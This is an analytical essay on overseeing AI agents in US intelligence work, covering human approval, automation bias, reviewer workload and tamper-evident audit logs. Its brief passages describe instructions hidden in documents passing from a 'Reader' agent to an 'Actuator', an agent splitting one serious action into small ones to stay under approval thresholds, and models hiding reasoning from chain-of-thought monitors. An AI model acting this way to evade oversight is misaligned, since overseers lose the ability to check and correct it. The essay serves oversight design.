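Agencies have reasons to relax the read-only rule. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025) presents agents that decide and act with minimal human intervention as a transformative capability for the US Department of Defense. If an agent can only read and propose, a person still has to file the report, request more collection and notify colleagues. ODNI's ICD 504 also requires agencies to automate data management and, as far as practicable, to tag their old records. Software has to write those tags, but it can store them in a separate table that points to the original records.

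The Five Eyes guidance, which the NSA (2026) joined in releasing, is much more cautious and recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out agents for almost all classified analysis, yet the CIA expects its officers to manage teams of them within a decade. Agencies will probably start with these limits and relax them as they gain experience, which the guidance also envisages. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added advice on live monitoring and ways to halt an agent.

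Filing, tasking and sending carry different risks. If an agent files a copy of the invoice in the wrong folder, someone can move it back. If it asks another service to monitor Professor Novak's telephone, cancelling the request will not undo monitoring that has already happened. A message to a foreign partner is even harder to take back, because the partner may pass it on.

An agency could therefore let an agent file copies through one narrow function and hold the agent's requests and messages in an outbox for approval. The Five Eyes guidance suggests separating a "Reader" from an "Actuator", so that the agent that opens untrusted documents cannot act on them. But the two still have to communicate, and if the Reader passes free text to the Actuator, instructions hidden in a document can pass with it.

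## When does human approval amount to a real check?

Holding an agent's messages in an outbox protects nobody if the person in charge of it approves them without reading them. The fourth requirement in the Novak case was ratification by a named person, but a click can record ratification even if that person reviewed nothing.

### Four kinds of human oversight

Officials often promise to keep a human "in the loop". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI chief, expected AI agents to be heavily involved in espionage, with a human still part of the process. An agency could keep such a promise in at least four ways, and these would protect Professor Novak to very different degrees.

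It could let a supervisor watch the tool at work and stop it, but the sentence about the professor would go out unless she noticed it in time. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026) expects the CIA to move in this direction, from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop" who manages teams of agents. It is a blog post by someone who heard Ellis speak that April.

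It could have someone review a sample. A reviewer who checks a random 5 per cent of the output has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing the Novak sentence, so sampling is more useful for measuring how often a tool goes wrong than for catching a particular error.

It could require approval of each item, so that nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. Only this is ratification.

Another possible purpose of human approval is to make someone answerable afterwards. ICD 505's rule that personnel are responsible for analysis that draws on AI serves this purpose. Having to explain a mistake may make people more careful, but an officer can be responsible for many outputs she has never seen.

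### What a reviewer needs

To approve the match between the invoice and the source's report, a reviewer has to open both documents, notice that they share only a name and a city, and consider how many Jan Novaks live in Vienna. This takes minutes. She also needs clearance to read the source's report, because if she can see only the tool's summary of it, she can't check the match against the report itself.

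The approver needs to know the subject, such as how common a name is in Central Europe, and the tool's typical errors, such as adding a weapons programme to any text about controlled valves. An expert on Austrian companies may not know the tool's errors, and an engineer who tests models may not know the subject.

The reviewer must be able to refuse in practice. If her manager counts approvals per hour, or if she must write a paragraph to reject an item but only click to accept it, she will accept more. She also needs the option of answering "I can't tell", because otherwise she has to record a doubt as a yes or a no.

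An AI tool's proposal must count as not accepted until a reviewer approves it. Some workflow software approves items automatically when a deadline passes, even if no one has reviewed them. Approval should also apply only to the version the reviewer read, so if the tool rewrites the sentence, the new version needs its own approval.

These conditions are design practices, not rules of US intelligence policy.

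### The workload

If a tool produces 2,000 proposals in an eight-hour day and one person has to approve them all, she has 14.4 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check 160 of them, or 8 per cent.

Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 proposals (2 per cent) are wrong and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors. Even if the agency hires the 12.5 people needed to check every proposal at three minutes each, they will catch 24 errors and miss 16.

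With only one reviewer, what happens to unreviewed proposals matters more than her skill. If she reviewed a random 160 of 2,000 proposals, she would see about three errors and catch two. If the other 1,840 take effect anyway, about 38 errors get through. If they wait for approval, about one does, but the agency loses the use of 1,840 proposals, nearly all of them correct, so her manager will soon suggest that she work faster.

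Reviewers also reject correct proposals. If they reject 5 per cent of the 1,960 correct ones, they lose 98 good proposals to catch 24 bad ones. This may still be worthwhile, because a false accusation usually does more harm than a missed link, but a wrong rejection can also be fatal. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

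### How often people accept wrong advice

The 60 per cent figure is invented. Experiments on automation bias give a rough idea of a realistic one, although most involve tasks much simpler than analysis.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who assessed NSPM-11, and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at an image that hid some of the aircraft's features. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested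 or was still in training, and whether it was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds that allowed it. They followed a well-tested human most often, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed an AI more often than a human. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent for those in between, and fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

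If the pattern holds in an intelligence agency, a half-day course on AI could make some reviewers worse. But switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore measures willingness to rely on a machine more than bias.

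Kahn and colleagues looked at mistakes more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Outcome | Cadets | Civilians |
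|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The table probably overstates this. The civilians would have had about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, 45 per cent with an AI adviser). The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included people whose first answer already matched the AI's and who had nothing to switch. This would also make the rates for wrong advice too low, because people who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer would not have switched either.

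The cadets did better, but training may not be the reason. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Designers could therefore help such reviewers by describing a tool's testing accurately, since an exaggerated account would mislead them.

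In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, unlike an analyst who opens a finished draft. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

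Language models write persuasively, which can make their errors harder for a reviewer to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Despite the course, these doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who got unaltered recommendations. The trial was small, but the task is close to what an analyst does when she checks a draft.

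None of these people were intelligence analysts. The VisPile trial did include six analysts, but nobody scored their conclusions. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, extends the concern to analysts by argument rather than experiment. It warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Analysts who share such work may spread an illusion of understanding. A second office may agree with the first only because both read the same AI-generated text.

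Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors as a tool becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images had one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A reviewer who sees one error in 50 proposals is much closer to the second condition. If developers reduce the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, four of the 2,000 proposals will be wrong, and reviewers may miss most of them.

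### Remedies

The best-known remedy is to have the reviewer judge first. The tool shows her the three Novak reports and reveals its proposal only after she has recorded whether they concern one man. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs on 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. An agency that chooses software by asking analysts what they like could easily reject the safer version.

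Requiring reviewers to write down their own judgment before they see the tool's answer takes nearly as long as doing the work without the tool, so it suits the few decisions that matter most. It doesn't help if the reviewer's first judgment is careless.

Another remedy is to keep the "approve" button inactive until the reviewer has opened each cited passage. This fits a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which, according to Kahn and colleagues, rated designs that promote critical engagement and independent verification as the most effective. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. But even if the program requires her to open each passage, a busy reviewer will learn to click through without reading. The program could instead ask a question that she can answer only by reading the source, such as "What birth year does the human source give for the buyer?" The right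 answer is "none", and a reviewer who has to type that is likely to notice that the year is missing.

An agency can also plant errors. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues failed in several attempts to make people more alert to rare targets. They succeeded with short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback, and the improvement carried over into periods when targets were rare.

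The agency can plant errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate instead of assuming it is 60 per cent. If it hides 20 known errors among her 160 items and she finds 12, her true rate is probably between 40 and 80 per cent. After a week and 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. Reviewing the planted items takes an eighth of her time. The program must also remove every planted error afterwards, or the agency will have added false information to its own intelligence.

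Two reviewers who see the same draft and the same reassuring score do not judge independently, so adding the second helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If each independently caught 60 per cent of errors, the 16 that get past one reviewer would fall to about six. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems that the automation had not reported. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error. A second reviewer is more useful if she gets the reports without the draft or the first reviewer's decision.

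The second reviewer could be another model. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by SCSP, the nonprofit that hosted an April 2026 conference on AI and intelligence, reports that a panel recommended small language models trained on narrow, vetted data. These models would detect adversaries' attempts to manipulate an AI's output before the output reaches a policymaker. Such a model doesn't get tired, but if its training data overlap with the first model's, it may rate the same wrong sentence as plausible.

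### When reviewers lose the skill

SCSP describes the CIA's plan as freeing officers from routine data sifting so they can concentrate on critical thinking, mentorship and high-stakes judgment. But officers develop much of that judgment by sifting data. Someone who has only ever approved summaries might not wonder why an invoice gives a birth year, but an analyst who has read several thousand shipping papers would, because invoices rarely include one.

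The clearest evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, looking only at examinations done without the AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

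The evidence is weaker for office work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But people are poor judges of how hard they have thought, and the survey cannot show whether the confidence or the level of critical thinking came first.

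An agency can maintain its analysts' skill at working without the tool, as airlines do with pilots' manual flying. Each month, analysts could work through some cases using only the raw reports, and supervisors could compare their results with the tool's. This practice would take up time that the agency bought the tool to save, so it is likely to be among the first things cut in a busy year. New analysts need it most because they have not already learned to work without the tool.

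### The CIA's AI-written report

Published accounts of the AI-generated report that Ellis announced in a speech on 9 April 2026 disagree about what the AI did. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), an unofficial repost of Politico's story, calls it the CIA's first "autonomous" intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) initially presents it as the first written without human involvement, then says only that it "may be". SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". Defense One reports only that the CIA used AI to generate it.

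None of these accounts gives the report's subject, sources or readers, or whether anyone compared it with those sources before it went out. "Autonomous" could mean that an agent chose the reports, wrote the text and sent it. It could also mean that an officer asked for a report on a set topic, the model wrote every word, and the officer read it before passing it on, which would be compatible with ratification.

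The kind of report also matters. Legal Tech Monitor describes it as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits human sources. If that is right, the machine may have turned an officer's notes into a raw report in the standard format, not a finished assessment. But Legal Tech Monitor's account is one attendee's blog, which is weak evidence, and Politico mentions the report in a story about analysis.

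In the same speech, Ellis promised that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", Simple News Channel reports. A tool could write an entire report without breaking that promise, as long as the key decisions are whether to send the report and what to do about it. But writing a report also involves decisions, such as which source to believe and what to leave out. In the Novak case, the tool made the decision that mattered, to treat two men as one, before there was any text to review.

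The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made a similar promise on 30 June, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). He also said the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course as it went. That is reasonable for a search tool whose mistakes an analyst can discard, but an agency can't correct course in the same way once a customer has acted on a false report.

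Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the April event, proposed letting analysts experiment widely with AI while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers. This boundary is clearer than "key decisions," because an inspector could test compliance by looking for AI text that reached a customer before a named person had reviewed it. Inspectors can't test compliance with a "key decisions" standard until the CIA defines the term.

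*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a report that circulated across the US military that same spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Citing CNN, The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says that service members were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials realised the claim was false. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war".

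The anonymous sources may have exaggerated how close the two countries came to war. Still, at least one person worked on the report with the chatbot and could have compared the claim with the evidence. The error resembles the invented weapons programme in the Novak sentence, and it got as far as an operation. The New Republic does not mention how the report was reviewed before it circulated.

### Martin on delegation

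In his September 2026 article in Studies in Intelligence, Martin starts from the idea that intelligence is itself a delegation. A minister already relies on analysts whose work she cannot repeat. On this view, giving work to an AI needs no special justification merely because the delegate is a machine, but each person who delegates needs good grounds for relying on their delegate.

The analyst can check the Novak sentence against the invoice and the source's report, which the minister cannot open. If the analyst approves the sentence without reading it, the minister believes she is relying on an expert when she is relying on software output that nobody has checked. Approval is therefore most valuable at the last point where someone has both the sources and the skill to judge them. That point usually comes before an assessment reaches a senior official, whose signature adds authority but seldom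 much checking.

The comparison between people and software also has limits. An intelligence service can question, retrain or dismiss a careless analyst, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful that a model lacks. A model's record on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to how it will perform on another, or how the next version the vendor installs will perform. A service can delegate work to an analyst partly because it trusts her character, but it has to base delegation to software on test results for that version and task.

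### Every item, the important items, or none

The argument for requiring approval of every item is that the rule is simple. Nothing takes effect until a named person accepts it, and no official has to decide in advance which items are harmless. This works for a tool that produces 50 proposals a day. But if the tool produces 2,000, a single reviewer working an eight-hour day has only 14.4 seconds for each, and the resulting approvals look the same in the records as careful ones.

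The alternative is to match the level of approval to the harm an error could do, as in the three levels suggested for merging records. The reviewer spends her 160 careful checks on the proposals that could do the most harm, and the rest stay in the workspace as suggestions. If the error rate among the proposals she checks is also 2 per cent, she approves about one wrong proposal. About 37 other wrong proposals stay in the workspace, where they do less harm.

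Requiring approval only for important actions is a weak check because an action's importance can change. A match between an invoice and a press article may look trivial at first but later support a sentence about a weapons programme. An agent could also divide one serious action into ten small ones, each below the threshold for approval. A cautious design requires approval of everything that supports a sentence, including the oldest match, before the sentence can leave the workspace. That may bring back much of the workload, but only for claims that somebody intends to use.

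Sceptics think that a weak human check is worse than none. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then lend legitimacy to faulty systems and help agencies and vendors escape accountability. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, a description that fits a reviewer with 14.4 seconds per item.

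Imperfect human review still reduces errors, but the benefit can disappear if the agency accepts a less accurate tool because a person will check its output. Suppose a tool makes 40 errors, a rate of 2 per cent, and reviewers catch 24 of them. If the developers let the rate rise to 5 per cent because they believe reviewers will catch the extra mistakes, the tool makes 100 errors and reviewers miss 40. The agency is then paying for review, but as many errors get through as would have with the better tool and no review.

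The sceptics are right that when a manager assigns 2,000 approvals a day, responsibility for the errors that get through should lie mainly with that manager, because nobody will check most of the output at that workload. Scaling approval to consequence is the best of the three policies, provided the agency measures what share of planted errors its reviewers catch and sets their workload accordingly. When the agency has no time to review an output, a notice that no person has checked it, like the one the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses, is more honest than a hurried approval.

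## What must be recorded so that an outsider can audit an analysis?

An auditor needs more than a name, a date and the word "approved" to judge, years later, how carefully anyone checked a draft. ICD 505 requires agencies to make their AI auditable but does not list what a log must contain. A developer can work out what to log from the questions an auditor would ask.

### The fields of a record

| The auditor's question | What the system has to store |
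|---|---|
| What did the tool see? | User, purpose, prompt, documents retrieved, documents withheld and why |
| What did it propose? | Model and version, settings, full output, including proposals that nobody used |
| What did the person change? | Each edit, with its author and the text before and after |
| Who approved it? | Named person, exact version, approval or refusal, reasons |
| Which rule applied? | The rule, its version and any waiver |

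Every entry also needs a time, because an approval that came before the last edit covers a different text.

Documents that never reached the model can matter as much as those that did. A report may be missing because the analyst lacks clearance for it, the search ranked it too low or she did not paste it in. ExecutiveBiz, a trade outlet for government contractors, summarises an article by Daniel Suitor, whose company helps intelligence organisations adopt AI. He points out that the reviewer, unlike the analyst, does not know what she left out of a prompt. He also wants each handoff to include a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected.

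Another reason to keep refused proposals is that they show how often the tool is wrong, whereas finished reports contain only the output that reviewers accepted.

### Searches that left no record

A log can have all these fields and still miss an action that its designers did not count as an event. One example comes from the FBI, although it involved an ordinary search filter, not AI. Since April 2024, the law has required FBI staff to get approval and write down their reasons before they search data collected under Section 702 of FISA for an American's details. It also requires the Justice Department to audit every such search.

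That August, the department's overseers learned that a filtering tool let staff search the data without anyone counting or tracking the searches, according to the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group. Users could narrow a set of results to particular people, including some Americans, and officials had not originally considered this a separate search. The FBI now records each use of the tool as several searches, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy about a review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff.

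The gap also affected the official statistics. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent, but only for searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* objects that the total number of searches for 2024 and 2025 is unknown, so nobody can calculate the real rate. The surveillance court ruled on such filters in March 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the government still had not published the ruling in late October, more than six weeks after the legal deadline.

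AI tools create many similar cases, because ranking, filtering and summarising can each single out a person. A developer can avoid the FBI's problem by logging every command that reaches the data, whatever its name. Lawyers can decide later which commands were searches, and auditors can then count them.

### A complete record for the Novak draft

The following record is an invented example for an agency that stores matches as proposals and requires a second person to confirm any match that supports finished intelligence.

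| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and date | No. 417, 3 March 2026 |
| User | A. Reiter, analyst |
| Purpose | "Identify buyers of controlled valves in Vienna", typed by Reiter |
| Models | Language model, version 4.2; matching program, version 1.8 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; random seed 5512; match threshold 14; assumed pool of ten million people |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, version 12, followed by "Who is Jan Novak and what has he bought?" |
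| Retrieved, 09:41 | Invoice, version 1; source's report, version 2; press article, version 1 |
| Withheld | One report, because Reiter does not belong to its programme; identifier in a sealed annex |
| Proposed matches | Invoice and source's report, 0.17 per cent likely; invoice and press article, 0.45 per cent likely |
| Output, 09:42 | "Professor Novak buys valves for a weapons programme." |
| Citation check | Purchase: source's report, passage 4. Professor: depends on both matches. Weapons programme: no passage |
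| Edit, 10:05 | Reiter replaced the sentence with "One human source reports that a Jan Novak in Vienna bought controlled valves." |
| Documents opened | Reiter: source's report. Lind: all three |
| Decision, 14:26 | B. Lind refused both matches ("Common name, no passport number") and approved the edited sentence, version 2 |
| Rules | ICD 203; ICD 206; ICD 505, paragraph D.6.b; agency rule on matches, version 2 |
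| AI notice | Attached |
| Hashes | Record 416: 9c41…; this record: e07b… |

An auditor could use this record to trace both errors in the draft (the unlikely matches and the unsupported claim about a weapons programme) and see that Reiter had opened only one of the three reports. If the agency had kept only the approved sentence, the tool would appear to have made no errors.

With the right clearance, the auditor could also open the withheld report. If it contains the buyer's passport number, Reiter was unable to identify him because of the agency's access rules, not because of the tool.

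### Protecting the log

People who might be blamed for an error should not be able to change the records of it. Append-only storage lets users add new records but not change old ones. Allowing the tool's account only to add rows gives partial protection, but a database administrator could still alter them. Some storage systems also prevent administrators from changing records until a set date.

Chained hashes make changes visible. The program computes each record's hash from its contents and the hash of the record before it:

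h(417) = H(record 417, h(416))

Suppose someone later changes Lind's refusal to an approval. The hash of record 417 will no longer match the one the program used for record 418, so a simple check will detect the change. But someone who controls the whole log can quickly recompute every later hash, and the forged chain will then pass the same check.

Someone else therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. The system could send it to the inspector general every hour without revealing anything about the log's contents. A forger would then have to change that copy too in order to alter records more than an hour old undetected. If the inspector general also keeps a copy of the log, she can restore deleted records and does not have to ask the office under review for the log.

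A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the program computed the hash. It does not prove that the record was true or complete, or that Lind read the reports she opened. The FBI could have chained every record in its log, and the log could still have shown no sign of the filter searches. A hash also does not identify who made an entry. That requires a digital signature or at least a personal account.

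An auditor cannot assume that every user has a personal account. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) covers a security evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that produced 40 recommendations. One was that the managers of a system find a way to identify the individual administrators who use a shared account. Another was for a check that staff review privileged users' logs as often as they should.

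### Why a replay may give a different answer

An auditor who reruns Reiter's prompt will probably get different text, because the program usually draws each next word at random, using the model's probabilities. If the model had a 90 per cent chance of repeating each word, it would reproduce the eight-word Novak sentence about 43 per cent of the time and a 200-word draft about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

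Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always choose the most likely word, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Servers process many requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes how the computer rounds its sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote parts of the software and got 1,000 identical answers, but the software ran more slowly.

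The model and the data also change. A vendor may have withdrawn version 4.2, and the search may now find a fourth report on Novak. Some tools change through use. GraphAware's *AI that gets better with use* describes a planned feature for the company's intelligence software that would periodically turn records of past questions into a "playbook" of search advice. The company says this method raised accuracy on its benchmark from 74 to 80.5 per cent. An auditor who replayed the analysis after an update would be using a later playbook than the analyst did.

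An agency should save the exact input and output, the version of each document and the order of the search results. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also keep the model. An auditor can then run the saved input through it 100 times to see how often it adds a weapons programme. If this happens 30 times, that would point to a systematic fault, whereas a single occurrence would suggest chance.

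### Is a model's stated reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments give reason to doubt that this text shows what caused the answer. An auditor who finds "the birth year shows that this is the professor" in the text may not have found the cause of the error.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

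A model's explanation after the fact can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the addition, its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that on such tasks, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about the wording of their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9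 per cent when the instruction concerned its final answer. This limited control makes a model less likely to tailor its reasoning to the reader, but the reasoning can still omit what influenced the model.

An auditor may treat a statement in the model's reasoning as a lead, but she can't infer anything from the absence of one. For example, matching two men with the same name is so easy that a model could do it without writing anything down. She can test a suspected cause by removing it and replaying the analysis. If "Professor" no longer appears when she removes the press article, the draft depended on that article, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

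### Obstacles to using the record

Commercial suppliers often keep their models closed, so the agency cannot inspect or store them. Some provide only a summary of the model's reasoning, which another model may have written. Staff may not know that a product contains AI. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the FBI could be certain whether a product contained AI only if the supplier provided a list of the software's components, which few did. A contract can require such a list, advance notice of updates and a full log of inputs and outputs.

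Secrecy divides the record among people who may not see each other's parts, and it also affects inspectors. The law gives the intelligence community's inspector general direct access to the information he needs, but his office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) says he has no technical means of reaching most records outside ODNI. His staff often have to rely on offices that may be close to the people under review, or even led by them. The report warns that this creates opportunities for concealment.

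Logs also grow faster than anyone can read them. Two offices have been reviewing every FBI search for an American in the Section 702 data. There were about 7,400 of these searches in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. An AI agent running one search every ten seconds would reach that number in less than 21 hours.

Auditors can begin with simple checks, such as listing every match below 1 per cent or every approval that took under 15 seconds. They can also take random samples. If 1 per cent of approvals break a rule, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. A sample would probably miss a rare breach, such as a single improper search for one person.

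A language model could summarise the whole log, but it might invent lines or leave out an important entry. To catch invented lines, an auditor needs a link from each line of the summary to the entries behind it, as GraphAware plans for its playbook. The links do not reveal omissions, so she also has to read a sample of entries that the summary does not mention, or plant a few known breaches in a copy of the log and check whether the model's summary of that copy includes them.

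### What inspectors general have published

Congress required the inspectors general responsible for intelligence agencies to audit the agencies' use of AI by December 2024. The audits covered each agency's efforts to adopt AI, its progress on the law's provisions and any barriers to faster adoption. The law did not require the inspectors general to check whether anyone could reconstruct a judgment made with AI.

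- The Justice Department's inspector general found the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in the early stages of using AI. The FBI was still compiling its first full inventory of AI uses. The DEA office had one AI tool, which another agency had supplied to sort and summarise foreign press reports. Ten of the 15 provisions that the auditors checked were waiting for action by ODNI.
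- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency followed ODNI's ethics principles but had no complete inventory of its AI. Its inspector general closed the recommendation to create one in March 2025.
- The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) gives the result of the NSA's audit in one sentence, which says the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI.
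- The Treasury Department Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) found no AI to audit in the Treasury's intelligence office, which lacked money and was waiting for guidance from the DNI.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) appears from its title to report a similar audit. The auditors at Justice and the Treasury describe interviewing people and reviewing documents, but not testing any tool's output. The missing inventories are a serious gap, because an auditor cannot ask for the log of a tool that nobody has listed.

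A more technical review exists but is classified. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) lists it as a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has integrated Maven, a programme that uses AI to find objects in imagery.

The most detailed public findings on record-keeping concern the FBI's searches. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that overseers began finding many improper searches in about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one user runs a long list of search terms at once, so one bad setting can cause many violations. An AI agent could repeat a mistake in the same way. In 2018 the surveillance court criticised the FBI's inadequate records of searches for Americans, and the next year the FBI changed its systems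 to make users record their reasons for each search.

By 2025 most of the remaining violations were slips such as typos. The inspector general credits several reforms, including advance approval and written reasons, so the improvement cannot be attributed to record-keeping alone. He also found that the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and duplicated the Justice Department's reviews.

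### Does full logging do harm?

Critics of full logging worry mainly that it could expose sources. A log that copies every prompt and passage brings together secrets that the agency otherwise keeps apart. The developer can reduce this risk by storing only identifiers and hashes in the log and leaving the text in the evidence store, under its original restrictions. An auditor would then need clearance for each report she opens, which would slow the audit.

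The log would also be a valuable target. A foreign service that stole it would learn what analysts are looking for and which explanations they have rejected, even without the reports. The agency can record everyone who reads the full log and require two people to open it. Retention limits also help, because an intruder cannot steal deleted text. The agency can delete old text without breaking the chain if the program builds the chain from a hash of the text rather than the text itself. The program should mix a secret random number into that hash and delete the number along with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a deleted name by hashing a list of likely names and finding the one that matches.

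The third objection is that analysts will avoid unpopular ideas if their managers can read every question they ask. Reiter might want to test whether an allied government is behind the valve purchases, but not want her name attached to the question. The FBI's experience offers some support. Its searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The oversight board's staff thought the reforms had deterred unnecessary searches but might also have made agents reluctant to run proper ones. Several officials told the Justice Department's inspector general that they were very concerned about missing threats.

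These figures do not isolate the effect of logging. FBI staff also need approval before such a search, and repeated careless violations have escalating consequences. Some of the apparent fall may also reflect filter searches that nobody counted. An analyst who asks a model for rival explanations faces less risk than an agent searching for an American, but she may still feel at risk if her manager reads the log.

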